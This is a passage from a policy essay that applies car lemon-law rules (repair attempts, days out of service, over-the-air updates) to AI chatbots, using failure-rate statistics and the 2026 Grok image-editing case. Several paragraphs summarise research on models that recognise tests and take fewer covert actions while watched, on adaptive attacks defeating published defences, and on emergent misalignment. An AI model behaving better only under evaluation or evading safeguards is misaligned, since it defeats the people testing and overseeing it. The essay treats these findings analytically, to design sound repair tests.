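A presumption should also soften a hard cut-off, but a Texas case suggests it doesn't always. Neal and Billie Garrett bought a new Tesla Model 3 in September 2018. Intermittent camera faults disabled its lane-departure, blind-spot and Autopilot functions, and they took it in for these problems seven times. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Decision and Order* of December 2020 records the first visit at 9,058 miles and the second at 24,431. The car had 50 miles on it when they bought it, so the second visit came 381 miles past the cut-off, and the Garretts had one qualifying attempt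 instead of four.

The hearings examiner accepted that fewer attempts can be enough, as a Texas appeals court had held in 1996, but found nothing in the facts to justify an exception. He also dismissed the claim because there was no sign of the fault after the last repair, and because he considered software programming a matter of design, which Tesla's warranty against defects in materials and workmanship did not cover. The Garretts would therefore probably have lost even with a lower odometer reading. Other software claims under an ordinary car warranty could fail on the design ground too.

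According to Tesla, the couple drove about 1,600 miles a month, twice the Texas average, so their two-year coverage lasted about one year. A mileage limit makes some sense for a car because parts wear out, but a limit on total conversations makes much less sense for a chatbot, because its millions of users would reach it almost at once. The coverage period for an AI system would have to be measured in months and continue when the developer replaced one version with the next. Otherwise, a developer that released a new version every few months would never reach the limit on failed repairs or days out of service.

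Complicated timing rules can defeat good claims too. Texas used to require two of the four repairs in the first 12 months or 12,000 miles, and the other two in the 12 months or 12,000 miles after the second repair, so four failures in the second year were not enough. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2070* removed that sequence in 2017.

### When the mechanic finds nothing

Some visits end without a repair because the mechanic can't find the cause. If those visits didn't count, a buyer with a hard-to-diagnose defect could keep going back without ever qualifying for a buyback or replacement.

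A California appeals court considered repeated failed repairs in Justice McDonald's opinion in *Oregel v. American Isuzu Motors, Inc.* (2001). Marcelino Oregel leased a new Isuzu Rodeo in 1998 and learned that it was leaking oil when his homeowners' association complained about the driveway. He took it to the dealer six times about the leak. The dealer tightened a part, replaced a gasket and repeatedly told him the leak was gone, but it kept coming back after about 500 miles.

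Isuzu agreed that four failed attempts would be a reasonable number but argued that it had made only one, when the dealer replaced the gasket. It said the mechanics had only looked for the leak on the other five visits. Its internal policy was to count a visit as an attempt only if the dealer replaced or adjusted a part.

The court rejected this argument. A buyer has to give the manufacturer a reasonable opportunity to repair the car, but is not responsible if the manufacturer does not take that opportunity or cannot find the problem. Oregel also did not have to prove what caused the leak. Isuzu's own expert blamed a loose drain plug, but could not explain how the mechanics had missed something so obvious six times.

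The jury also awarded a civil penalty against Isuzu equal to Oregel's $11,131.82 in damages, and the court held that the jury could treat Isuzu's counting policy as unreasonable and as evidence of bad faith. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles similarly counts a visit that fails to fix the car, unless the failure was the consumer's fault.

I think the Oregel rule is among the most useful parts of car law for AI.

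Software engineers often close a complaint because they cannot reproduce the failure, and this is likely to happen often with a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time. Isuzu's policy would never count those complaints, but under the court's rule, a developer that received a usable report and found nothing would have used one of its permitted repair attempts. Whether a remote update counts as a repair attempt is a separate problem.

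Florida's statute also covers vehicles with warranties from several manufacturers, and the legislature did not intend the buyer to establish the presumption against each of them. If a bank deploys a chatbot and blames the model's developer for its failures, the bank's customers should likewise not have to start a new count.

### Why a loaner stops the clock in Texas

Texas excludes from the 30 days any period when the manufacturer lends the owner a comparable vehicle while a franchised dealer makes the repair. The Texas Occupations Code gives no reason for the exception, but another provision requires the manufacturer to reimburse reasonable costs that result from "loss of use". An owner with a comparable loaner has lost little use, and the exception also gives manufacturers a reason to lend cars.

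Its drawback is that a repair can go on for months. If Reyes drove a loaner for 90 days while the dealer waited for a part, she would have only one repair attempt and no qualifying days out of service. The other four states' presumptions have no such exception.

### Three kinds of downtime for an AI system

None of the AI liability bills discussed earlier seems to count downtime, so anyone drafting such a rule would have to start from the one for cars. The car statutes count days out of service "by reason of repair", which would exclude an ordinary outage, when servers fail and the whole chatbot goes offline. Customers may deserve a credit for the lost day, but the outage isn't evidence that the developer is struggling to fix a safety defect.

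A function that the developer has disabled for safety is a closer match to a car in the shop. Suppose a chatbot has a memory feature that carries details from one conversation to the next, and the developer learns that the chatbot is coaching some teenagers in self-harm when the feature is on. The developer switches the feature off while engineers work on a repair. Subscribers can still use the rest of the chatbot, so the law would have to count days out of service for the disabled function, not just for the whole system.

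The developer might instead move everyone to an older model that has a safe version of the feature. This is like providing a loaner car, and under the Texas rule the days users spent on the older model would not count as out of service if it was comparable. The older model should also have to be free of the defect, but it may not be, because successive models from one developer often share training data and safeguards.

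### The incentive to leave an unsafe function on

Copying the car rule for disabled functions would penalize developers for switching off a dangerous feature while they repair it. Suppose a developer switches off the memory feature on June 1 and restores it on July 16 after a 45-day repair. That counts as 45 days out of service, well over California's limit. If the developer instead left the feature on during the same repair, it would have no days out of service, even though teenagers would be using the dangerous version the whole time.

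This problem mostly doesn't arise with cars because a mechanic needs the car to repair it. The New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs defines days out of service as days at a repair facility. A dealer could stop more days from accruing by returning the car unrepaired, but under *Oregel* that visit would count as a failed attempt. Software engineers can repair a copy while customers use the original, so downtime depends largely on how cautious the developer is.

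The threat of injury suits does give a developer a reason to turn the feature off, because one that knowingly left it on would face serious liability if a child died. But that liability depends on harm occurring and on someone connecting it to the feature and suing, whereas the downtime penalty would be nearly certain.

The table shows how many days would count under five possible rules. The limits and weights are illustrative.

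| Rule | Feature off for all 45 days | Feature on for all 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Count days when the feature is off | 45 | 0 |
| Same, but exempt prompt suspension | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but exempt days with a comparable substitute | 0 if there is one, otherwise 45 | 0 |
| Count every day from report to repair | 45 | 45 |
| Count every day, with unsafe days tripled | 45 | 135 |

Exempting the days when a developer has promptly suspended an unsafe feature would remove the penalty for caution. But a developer that left the feature on would still have no days counted against it, and would keep its customers happy in the meantime. The exemption would also let a developer switch off a function that people had paid for and never restore it. A time limit, perhaps 30 days, would reduce that abuse, but would bring back some of the incentive to leave the feature on whenever a repair was likely to take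 longer.

Counting every day from report to repair works better because the developer cannot lower its count by leaving the feature on. Counting each day the unsafe feature stays on as three also gives the developer a reason to turn it off. With a limit of 60, a developer facing a 45-day repair could leave the feature on for at most seven days. Those seven days would count as 21 and the other 38 would bring the total to 59, while an eighth unsafe day would raise the total to 61.

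Under this rule, a developer might switch off a useful function because of one false report, and a blind customer who relies on a chatbot to describe photographs would lose a good deal. The clock should therefore start only when a report contains enough detail for the developer to investigate. It should not wait for the developer to confirm the defect, because developers would then benefit from investigating slowly. The ten days Florida allows for responding to a buyer's letter would be a sensible starting point for ordinary defects, but far too long for a chatbot that is helping a child plan a suicide.

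Subscribers who lose a paid function still need some protection, but their loss should be counted separately and lead at most to a refund. The Texas exception fits that count well. A developer that kept a tested older version ready could then disable a dangerous feature the day it was reported, and its customers would lose very little.

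## Deciding whether a repair to an AI system has failed

If a clock runs from report to repair, there must be a way to tell when the repair has worked. This is usually easy with a car, because a fault such as brake failure either returns or doesn't. When Ana Reyes's steering cut out again nine days after the dealer replaced the sensor, she knew the repair had failed. It is harder with an AI system, which may handle the same kind of request safely 999 times and dangerously once, both before and after a repair. A repair changes the *failure rate*, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The number of opportunities, such as miles driven or conversations held, is the system's *exposure*.

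### What a bare count would measure

Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and gives a child dangerous self-harm advice in one conversation per million. That makes 1,000 failures a day, or one every 86 seconds. If a single new failure proved that a patch had failed, each patch would fail within minutes of its release, and the developer would quickly use up the two chances California gives to repair a life-threatening defect. Even a patch that made the chatbot a hundred times safer would count as a failed repair, because it would still leave ten failures a day.

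A small competitor with one failure per 100,000 conversations would be ten times as dangerous, but at 10,000 conversations a day it would fail only once every ten days. A bare count of failures would therefore make the safer system look like the lemon. The count also rises when a company searches its own logs for failures, so judging systems by it would reward companies for not searching.

A rate avoids both problems, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the denominator. Dividing the 1,000 daily failures by a billion conversations gives a negligible rate because most of those conversations are about things like spreadsheets and recipes. If only 500,000 of them involve a child talking about self-harm, the chatbot fails in one in 500 (0.2%) of the conversations where it could fail. A repair should have to lower this second rate, which is the one a parent would want to know.

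### Setting a threshold

A limit on the failure rate alone is too lenient on very large systems. One failure in 10,000 opportunities might be tolerable in a product with 10,000 opportunities a month, but with ten million it means 1,000 failures a month. The threshold for each severity class can therefore combine a maximum failure rate, *r*, with a maximum expected number of failures a month, *H*. If a system has *E* relevant opportunities a month, its allowed rate is *r* or *H*/*E*, whichever is lower.

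The table applies this formula to two systems. The values are illustrative, and a legislature or regulator would have to choose real ones.

| Severity | Ceiling *r* | Monthly limit *H* | Allowed rate with 10,000 opportunities | Allowed rate with 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury likely, such as helping a child plan suicide | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
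| Serious harm but little danger to life, such as undressing a stranger in a photograph | 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Inconvenience, such as garbling a spreadsheet | 1 in 50 | None | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

The formula does to some extent punish large developers for being popular, and they would object to that. But failing 1,000 children is worse than failing ten, whichever company does it. A large developer also collects enough data to measure a very low rate, which a small one often can't do.

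### How many clean tests prove a repair

Suppose the old failure rate was 0.2%, the developer ships a fix, and a tester then runs 1,000 relevant conversations without a failure. This result does not prove that the fix reduced the failure rate. If the fix had done nothing, each conversation would still have a 99.8% chance of going well, and the chance that all 1,000 went well would be 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%.

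If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ for small rates. Statisticians usually want this chance to be 5% or less, and it falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound | What it proves if the old rate was 0.2% |
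|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Nothing |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Nothing |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Some improvement, but only just |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | At least a tenfold cut |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need nearly 2,400 trials to prove any improvement.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester sends 1,500 rewordings of one sentence, a filter that recognises the sentence will catch them all, but the tester will learn little about how the system responds to a child who puts the question differently.

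Requiring zero failures would also reject most repairs that only just meet the standard. A repair that cut the failure rate exactly tenfold, to 0.02%, would on average fail three times in 15,000 trials, so it would have only about a 5% chance of passing. To pass comfortably, a repair would have to be far better than the standard. A fairer test allows a few failures and uses enough trials to make up for them.

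### Comparing failures before and after

Field data (records of what happened to real users) avoid the problem of unrealistic tests but usually contain few failures. If reviewers find 12 failures in a month before the fix and 5 in the month after it, with equal exposure, the fix appears to have worked because failures fell by more than half.

If the fix had done nothing, each of the 17 failures would have been equally likely to fall in either month, like 17 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of five or fewer falling in the second month would then be 9,402 in 131,072, or about 7%. This figure, the one-sided *p*-value, is just above the usual 5% cutoff. With four failures after the fix instead of five, it would have been about 4%.

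The same 17 failures are also evidence against the developer if it claimed a large improvement. If the fix had cut the failure rate tenfold, only about one failure in 11 should have come after it, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about 1.5%. So the data cannot show that the fix had any effect, and they come close to ruling out the tenfold cut that a serious defect needs. Which finding matters depends on what the law requires the developer to prove.

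Comparisons like this can also mislead if something other than the system changes. Publicity may bring in more reports, or a school holiday may reduce the number of children using a homework assistant. Reviewers would have to count opportunities for failure as well as failures, and use the same method in both months.

### Who should carry the uncertainty

If users had to prove that a repair had failed, a developer would benefit from having little data. A fix that left the failure rate at 0.2% would produce no failures in a 100-conversation test about 82% of the time, and few parents can run even that many conversations. The Garretts lost their Tesla case in Texas partly because nobody saw the camera fault after the last repair. An AI developer with the same advantage could answer almost any complaint by pointing out that the failure hadn't happened again recently.

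Putting the burden of proof on the developer produces the opposite error. If the rule required 1,500 trials without a failure, a repair that cut the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.02% would still count as failed about a quarter of the time.

If a defect is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, the developer should have to show that the repair worked, because it holds the logs and can pay for more trials to reduce the uncertainty. If a person needs a minute to judge each answer, 15,000 answers take 250 hours, which is a modest cost for a company with millions of users. The presumptions in car law similarly shift the burden to the manufacturer. For a minor defect, such as a garbled spreadsheet, it is reasonable to ask the customer to show that the fault continues.

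Repeated testing weakens either rule. A worthless fix has a 5% chance of passing one properly designed test, but the chance rises to 40% if the developer can run ten such tests and report the best result. The chance is also 40% that the developer can find a patch that passes by testing ten worthless ones once each. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good repair, a regulator that tests the repair every month has a 46% chance of wrongly failing it within a year.

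The usual correction is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% error allowance among them. With ten tests, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, and the number of failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 0.2% rises from about 1,500 to about 2,650. The tester also has to decide beforehand when to stop, because each daily check of the results counts as another test if the tester can stop on a good day.

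### What a repair consists of, and how it can miss

A mechanic replaces a part. An AI developer has roughly four options, and they differ in how far their effects spread.

The quickest repair is to change the instructions, the hidden text that a system sends to the model along with the user's words. This takes minutes, but the rest of the conversation also influences the model, so it may not follow the new instruction. A change can also cause a *regression*, in which a behaviour that worked before an update fails after it. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI traced the posts to an update, live for 16 hours, that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people.

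A developer can instead add a filter, usually a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. The filters were a real improvement, but the people who broke them found approaches that the machine-written attacks had not covered.

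Further training changes the model itself, using examples of the right behaviour. The effects can spread well beyond those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes. The trained model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Although no developer would choose that training set as a repair, the experiment shows that a tester who checks only the behaviour under repair can miss changes in the model's other behaviour.

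The last option is to replace the model with a new version, which can remove the old failure but introduce others. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later reported that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. It had no test specifically for flattery, and it released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

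Any of these repairs can also be too specific to the reported failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences, including ones based on instructions, filters and training. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Retesting a patch with the prompts from the complaint repeats the mistake in those original evaluations. The remedy is a *held-out test set*, test cases that the developer never sees while making the repair.

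Even when test cases are held out, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test item as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

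A repair can appear to succeed because the AI system recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Across 26 tests, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and that the actions became more common without it. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the laboratory, though the researchers could not determine how much.

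Volkswagen did something similar on purpose when it programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. Regulators caught the company partly through measurements on the road. Evaluators can similarly test an AI system through the public product, using ordinary accounts, and check the results against field data.

### Grok's image editing in 2026

In January 2026, xAI announced a series of restrictions on sexualised image editing, and journalists and researchers tested them almost immediately. The episode is probably the best public record, though an unplanned one, of repeated repairs to an AI system.

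Users of X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. PPC Land (2026) dates the launch of this editing feature to December 29, 2025, but people were already getting such pictures from Grok before then. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, draws on 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1. Of all the images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18. Users got these pictures with plain requests, without a jailbreak.

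In nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 41% of them, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that xAI at first described an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing it.

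The first restriction came on January 9, when users on X began getting a message from Grok that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Fortune (2026) noted that subscribers had payment details on file, so the company could in theory identify abusers more easily. This was a weak repair because it limited who could use the function without changing the function itself. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without a subscription.

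On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in photographs (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked such requests from places where the images were illegal. The same day, Musk asked on X whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. TechSpot reported that The Verge had succeeded, finding that free accounts in the UK, where the block applied, could still use Grok to undress real women and put them in sexualised poses.

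Reuters ran the most useful test, which The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, in which they were clothed, and asked Grok to put the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose. They often added that the person had not agreed. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. Reuters asked the company for comment and then ran a second batch on January 27 and 28, in which Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%.

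Reuters could not tell whether the fall came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. A standard comparison of the two batches gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.08, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Even if Grok had improved, it was still failing most of the time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly the same requests, which shows that the behaviour could be prevented. xAI did not answer detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

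The evidence of a change in public posts is better. AI Forensics found that by January 13 and 14, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This is a share of images produced, not of requests made, so it would also have fallen if subscribers had asked for such images less often. Still, Reuters also reported that the public flood of these images had stopped. AI Forensics could still get sexualised images of people from Grok on January 20, which is compatible with the public decline if X repaired the public account but left other routes open.

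Courts and regulators then had to decide whether these repairs were good enough. At a hearing in Amsterdam in March, xAI argued that it had tightened its safeguards in January, could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). According to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*, the judge thought the company's efforts might not have gone far enough. On March 26 the court banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. The penalty is capped at €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and PPC Land reports that the cap applies to each of three companies.

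The order also barred X from offering Grok while anyone could still exploit it to make illegal images. Read literally, that sets the permitted failure rate at zero, which no number of clean trials can prove. xAI argued, reasonably, that no safeguard stops everything, but that is a poor defence for a system that complied with two requests in three. Setting a maximum failure rate above zero would have dealt with both problems. The court did require the companies to explain in writing, to the Dutch charity that sued them, how they had complied.

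Canada's privacy commissioner also left X Corp. and X.AI to show that their repairs worked. The investigation began on January 15, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its findings on June 11 in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The commissioner found the current safeguards insufficient and recommended suspending the function until better ones were in place, but could not compel this, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies rejected the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do. They will still send the commissioner regular reports to "explain and demonstrate the effectiveness of their safeguards", according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes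 violated Canada's privacy law*.

Reports of a WIRED investigation appeared a day later. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), WIRED had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the January restrictions were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Hosted images are weaker evidence of a failed repair than new ones, since some may date from before the fix. They do show that a repair to what a system generates leaves its earlier output online.

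In early December 2026, the main cases remain open. On October 14, Ofcom, the British media regulator, narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and promised a further update this year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission has not decided its case either (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools has just taken effect. New plaintiffs allege that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children, Hutchinson reported in November (*Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a later retest with counts like Reuters's, so outsiders have no good estimate of Grok's present failure rate.

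### A specimen test for a failed repair

The testers of Grok used different definitions and accessed the system in different ways, and nobody had set a passing score or a deadline for reaching it. This suggests that a rule would need to specify all four, as the sample rule below does for the same behaviour. The sample assumes a system with at most 500,000 relevant requests a month, so the ceiling of one failure in 500 applies. Its wording and numbers are illustrative and don't come from any statute or bill.

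The behaviour to be repaired is editing a photograph of a real person to show that person undressed, in underwear or swimwear, or in a sexual pose, when the request states or implies that the person has not agreed. This applies whatever the wording, language, country, account type or app. A report with enough detail to investigate starts a 45-day period, and the developer must ship its repair by day 15. An independent tester sends 5,000 requests that the developer has never seen, from ordinary accounts, through every app and website that offers the function. The repair fails if more than four requests produce the behaviour. The tester also examines equally large random samples of real editing requests from before and after the repair, using the same method for both. The repair fails unless the behaviour has become rarer, with a one-sided *p*-value of 5% or less. To check for excessive refusals,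 the tester sends 1,000 harmless requests, such as changing a background, before and after the repair. The repair fails if the share refused rises by more than two percentage points. Each repair gets one test, and a repair that has not passed every part by day 45 counts as a failed repair attempt, unless the tester caused the delay.

The third paragraph allows four failures in 5,000, which makes it much fairer than a rule that allows none. A system still failing at the ceiling rate of 0.2% would pass only about 3% of the time. A system failing at 0.05% would pass about 89% of the time, and one failing at 0.02% would pass more than 99% of the time. At the rate Reuters measured in late January, Grok would have reached its fifth failure after seven or eight requests, and the tester could have stopped there.

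The fourth paragraph guards against a model that recognises the test, but it works only if there are enough failures to compare. If the earlier sample contains only four, even a perfect repair gives a *p*-value of about 6%, so the tester would have to draw larger samples. Strangers also have to read users' requests and look at their photographs, so access needs strict limits.

Tests of this kind would have to use photographs of consenting adults, as the Reuters reporters did. In many countries a tester who got the system to produce a sexual image of a child would commit a crime, so lawmakers would need to authorise tests for this worst version of the defect or rely on indirect evidence of it.

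## Repairs delivered over the air

Each time the dealer worked on Ana Reyes's hatchback, she got a repair order that listed the date, her complaint and the mechanic's work. Four of those repair orders would be most of the evidence in her lemon-law case. If the manufacturer had instead sent new steering software to the car overnight, she would have no repair orders and perhaps wouldn't know that anyone had attempted a repair. Chatbot developers make nearly all their repairs this way, so a lemon law for AI systems needs some other proof of repair attempts.

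### What disappears with the visit to the dealer

Suppose Reyes reports the steering fault through the manufacturer's app on a Monday, and the car installs software version 4.2 on Thursday night. The message on her screen mentions "improvements and minor fixes". When the steering cuts out again nine days later, she can prove that she complained, but not that the manufacturer tried to repair the steering and failed.

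Besides repairing the steering, version 4.2 probably changes other things, such as the brakes, the maps and the heating. If the update improves the steering but makes the brakes grab, the manufacturer has repaired one defect and created another, which rarely happens when a mechanic fits a new steering motor.

The update also goes to every car with the same software, including thousands whose owners never complained. Lemon laws treat each car separately, so four failed updates might give a claim to Reyes but not to her neighbour, although the manufacturer made the same four attempts on both cars.

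Even a remote repair doesn't reach every car at once, so two owners of the same model can have different software on the same day. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to update Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, over the air. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the company had dealt with about 90% of them by the end of March 2024. At the end of 2025, 23,728 cars still needed the update.

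The last difficulty comes at the hearing, often many months after the complaint. By then Reyes's car may have received five more software versions, and the manufacturer can suggest that one of them fixed the fault. She can't reinstall version 4.2 to prove otherwise. In Texas this could defeat her claim, because the buyer has to show that the defect still exists after the last repair.

### How lemon-law cases have handled updates

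In *Lemon Laws*, a 2016 article in The National Law Review, lawyers at the firm Varnum imagined a Tesla with a single software bug that takes more than four updates over two years to fix. They asked what would count as a repair, and whether the manufacturer would have to replace the car or refund its price. They also asked whether, if every car on the same platform had the bug, the company should recall them all or let the public wait for the next update. They didn't answer these questions, but they thought legislatures might have to add remote updates to the lemon laws.

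Their one real example was a Tesla Model X. *Man Sues Tesla Over ‘Rushed’ Model X, Cites Design and Software Flaws* (Roberts, 2016) reported that Barrett Lyon, a California internet entrepreneur, was suing for a refund of $161,970. Lyon said the car's doors had smashed into his wife and into parked cars, and that its self-parking feature stopped short of his garage. His suit listed two visits to a service centre, which he said could no longer offer timely appointments because many customers had similar problems. In late June Tesla agreed to buy the car back, and it sent out an update that fixed the faults at about the same time.

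Varnum's lawyers took this as a sign that companies might not expect customers to wait for an update. One settlement with a customer who owned three Teslas and had a reporter's attention is weak evidence for that. If Tesla had fought the case, it could have argued that nothing was left to repair by the time of the trial.

Honda made roughly that argument in a case that the Florida New Motor Vehicle Arbitration Board's *Quarterly Case Summaries* (2021) describe. The left side of the instrument screen in a 2019 Honda Insight kept going black, and the navigation screen sometimes took ten minutes to restart while the owner, Manning, was driving. Honda had already replaced all three hardware components, so its representative suspected a software bug. He testified that the car had received the latest update in October 2020 and that this could have fixed the problem. In February 2021 the board awarded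 Manning a refund anyway.

It is unclear from the board's summary whether the update was a repair attempt, but the case suggests that a manufacturer needs more than the possibility of a cure. Manning also had a video of the black screen, and one of Honda's own witnesses had filmed it too. A recording remains available after an update, as a saved conversation would for a chatbot user.

In a second Honda case that month, a technician installed a software update when the owner, Zermeno, visited the dealer. Honda's technical line later told the technician that the fault was "a known issue" with no repair available, and Zermeno got a refund. The installation gave the case a dated visit to count, whereas the same software sent overnight might have left no record in it.

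In another claim, about Autopilot in a Tesla Model X, the board found that one visit before the owners' written notice, plus the final repair attempt, was enough because the defect was safety-related. Florida's arbitrators can therefore accept fewer attempts when a defect is dangerous, even though the state's presumption sets no lower number for safety defects.

No court or state agency seems to have ruled directly on whether a remote update is a repair attempt. In the Garretts' case, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles worked from a list that gave the date and odometer reading for each of nine service visits but included no remote updates. Tesla had offered the couple half the cost of an upgrade to its self-driving system, and it argued that the upgrade had made the errors go away. The company had also asked Neal Garrett to photograph the error messages for its engineers.

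A federal judge came closer to the question in March 2025, in a suit over the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car. The buyers alleged that a software update helped predict battery failures but did not prevent them. Jaguar Land Rover replied that it had provided the free repairs its warranty promised. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge refused to dismiss the warranty claims, reasoning that a failed repair attempt does not give buyers what they paid for. He noted that courts often read a promise of repairs as a promise that the repairs will work. This is much better for customers than Crandall's reading of computer warranties, under which a company could keep its promise by attempting repairs indefinitely. The judge had to assume that the buyers' allegations were true, and he said it was a close question whether the repair had failed.

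Jaguar also argued that a defect found in all its cars must be a design defect, which its warranty did not cover. The judge found this puzzling, because bad materials or a badly run assembly line can cause the same defect in every car. His reasoning applies less well to software, which has no materials or assembly line. Every copy of a program has the same bug because someone wrote the program that way, and the Texas examiner treated software as design for much the same reason. A lemon law for AI would therefore have to cover design defects explicitly, or it would exclude nearly everything that goes wrong.

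Remote repairs also weaken the limit on days out of service, since a car waiting for an update stays with its owner and no dealership would log those days. The Jaguar buyers said the company had told them not to charge their cars above 75% or park them indoors. In another Florida case, a Lexus owner parked her car for 11 weeks because the dealer had no replacement for a recalled fuel pump. The board refused to count that time because the Covid-19 pandemic had caused the delay, which suggests that it might count such days in an ordinary year.

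### Why a remote fix can still be a recall

Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy. The duty arises from the defect, so it applies whether the repair takes a mechanic or a download. NHTSA reminded Tesla of this in October 2021, after the company sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights but did not file a recall. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has filed recalls for software it had already replaced.

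A recall provides some of what an ordinary update lacks. Justia's *Tesla Model S 2013*, a copy of the Autopilot recall notice, shows that Tesla mailed letters to owners on February 10, 2024, about two months after filing. A notice can also identify the exact repair. *Safety Recall NHTSA · 24V153000* (2024), an entry about sounds that warn pedestrians of an approaching Tesla, names 2023.44.30.14 as the release that contained the fix. The same page has the standard instruction to contact a dealer and schedule the repair, which dates from when every recall involved a visit.

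But the notice may come long after the repair. In a case like Reyes's, some 2023 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars lost power-steering assistance, which made them harder to steer, especially at low speed. According to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix*, a post on a vendor's blog, Tesla began sending out the fix on October 19, 2023, but filed the recall only on February 19, 2025. For those 16 months, an owner could have had a repaired car without any recall notice that it had been defective. NHTSA closed its investigation of about 376,000 cars in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and Basenor gives the fall in complaints after the fix as a key reason. That fall is encouraging but is weaker evidence than a count of steering failures, since owners who have been told of a fix may stop reporting.

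Customers keep their own claims after a recall. The judge in the Jaguar case held that the federal recall law does not block state warranty claims for damages, because Congress preserved them in the statute. Reyes could therefore accept a recall update and still seek a buyback if the update failed.

### NHTSA's check on the Autopilot recall

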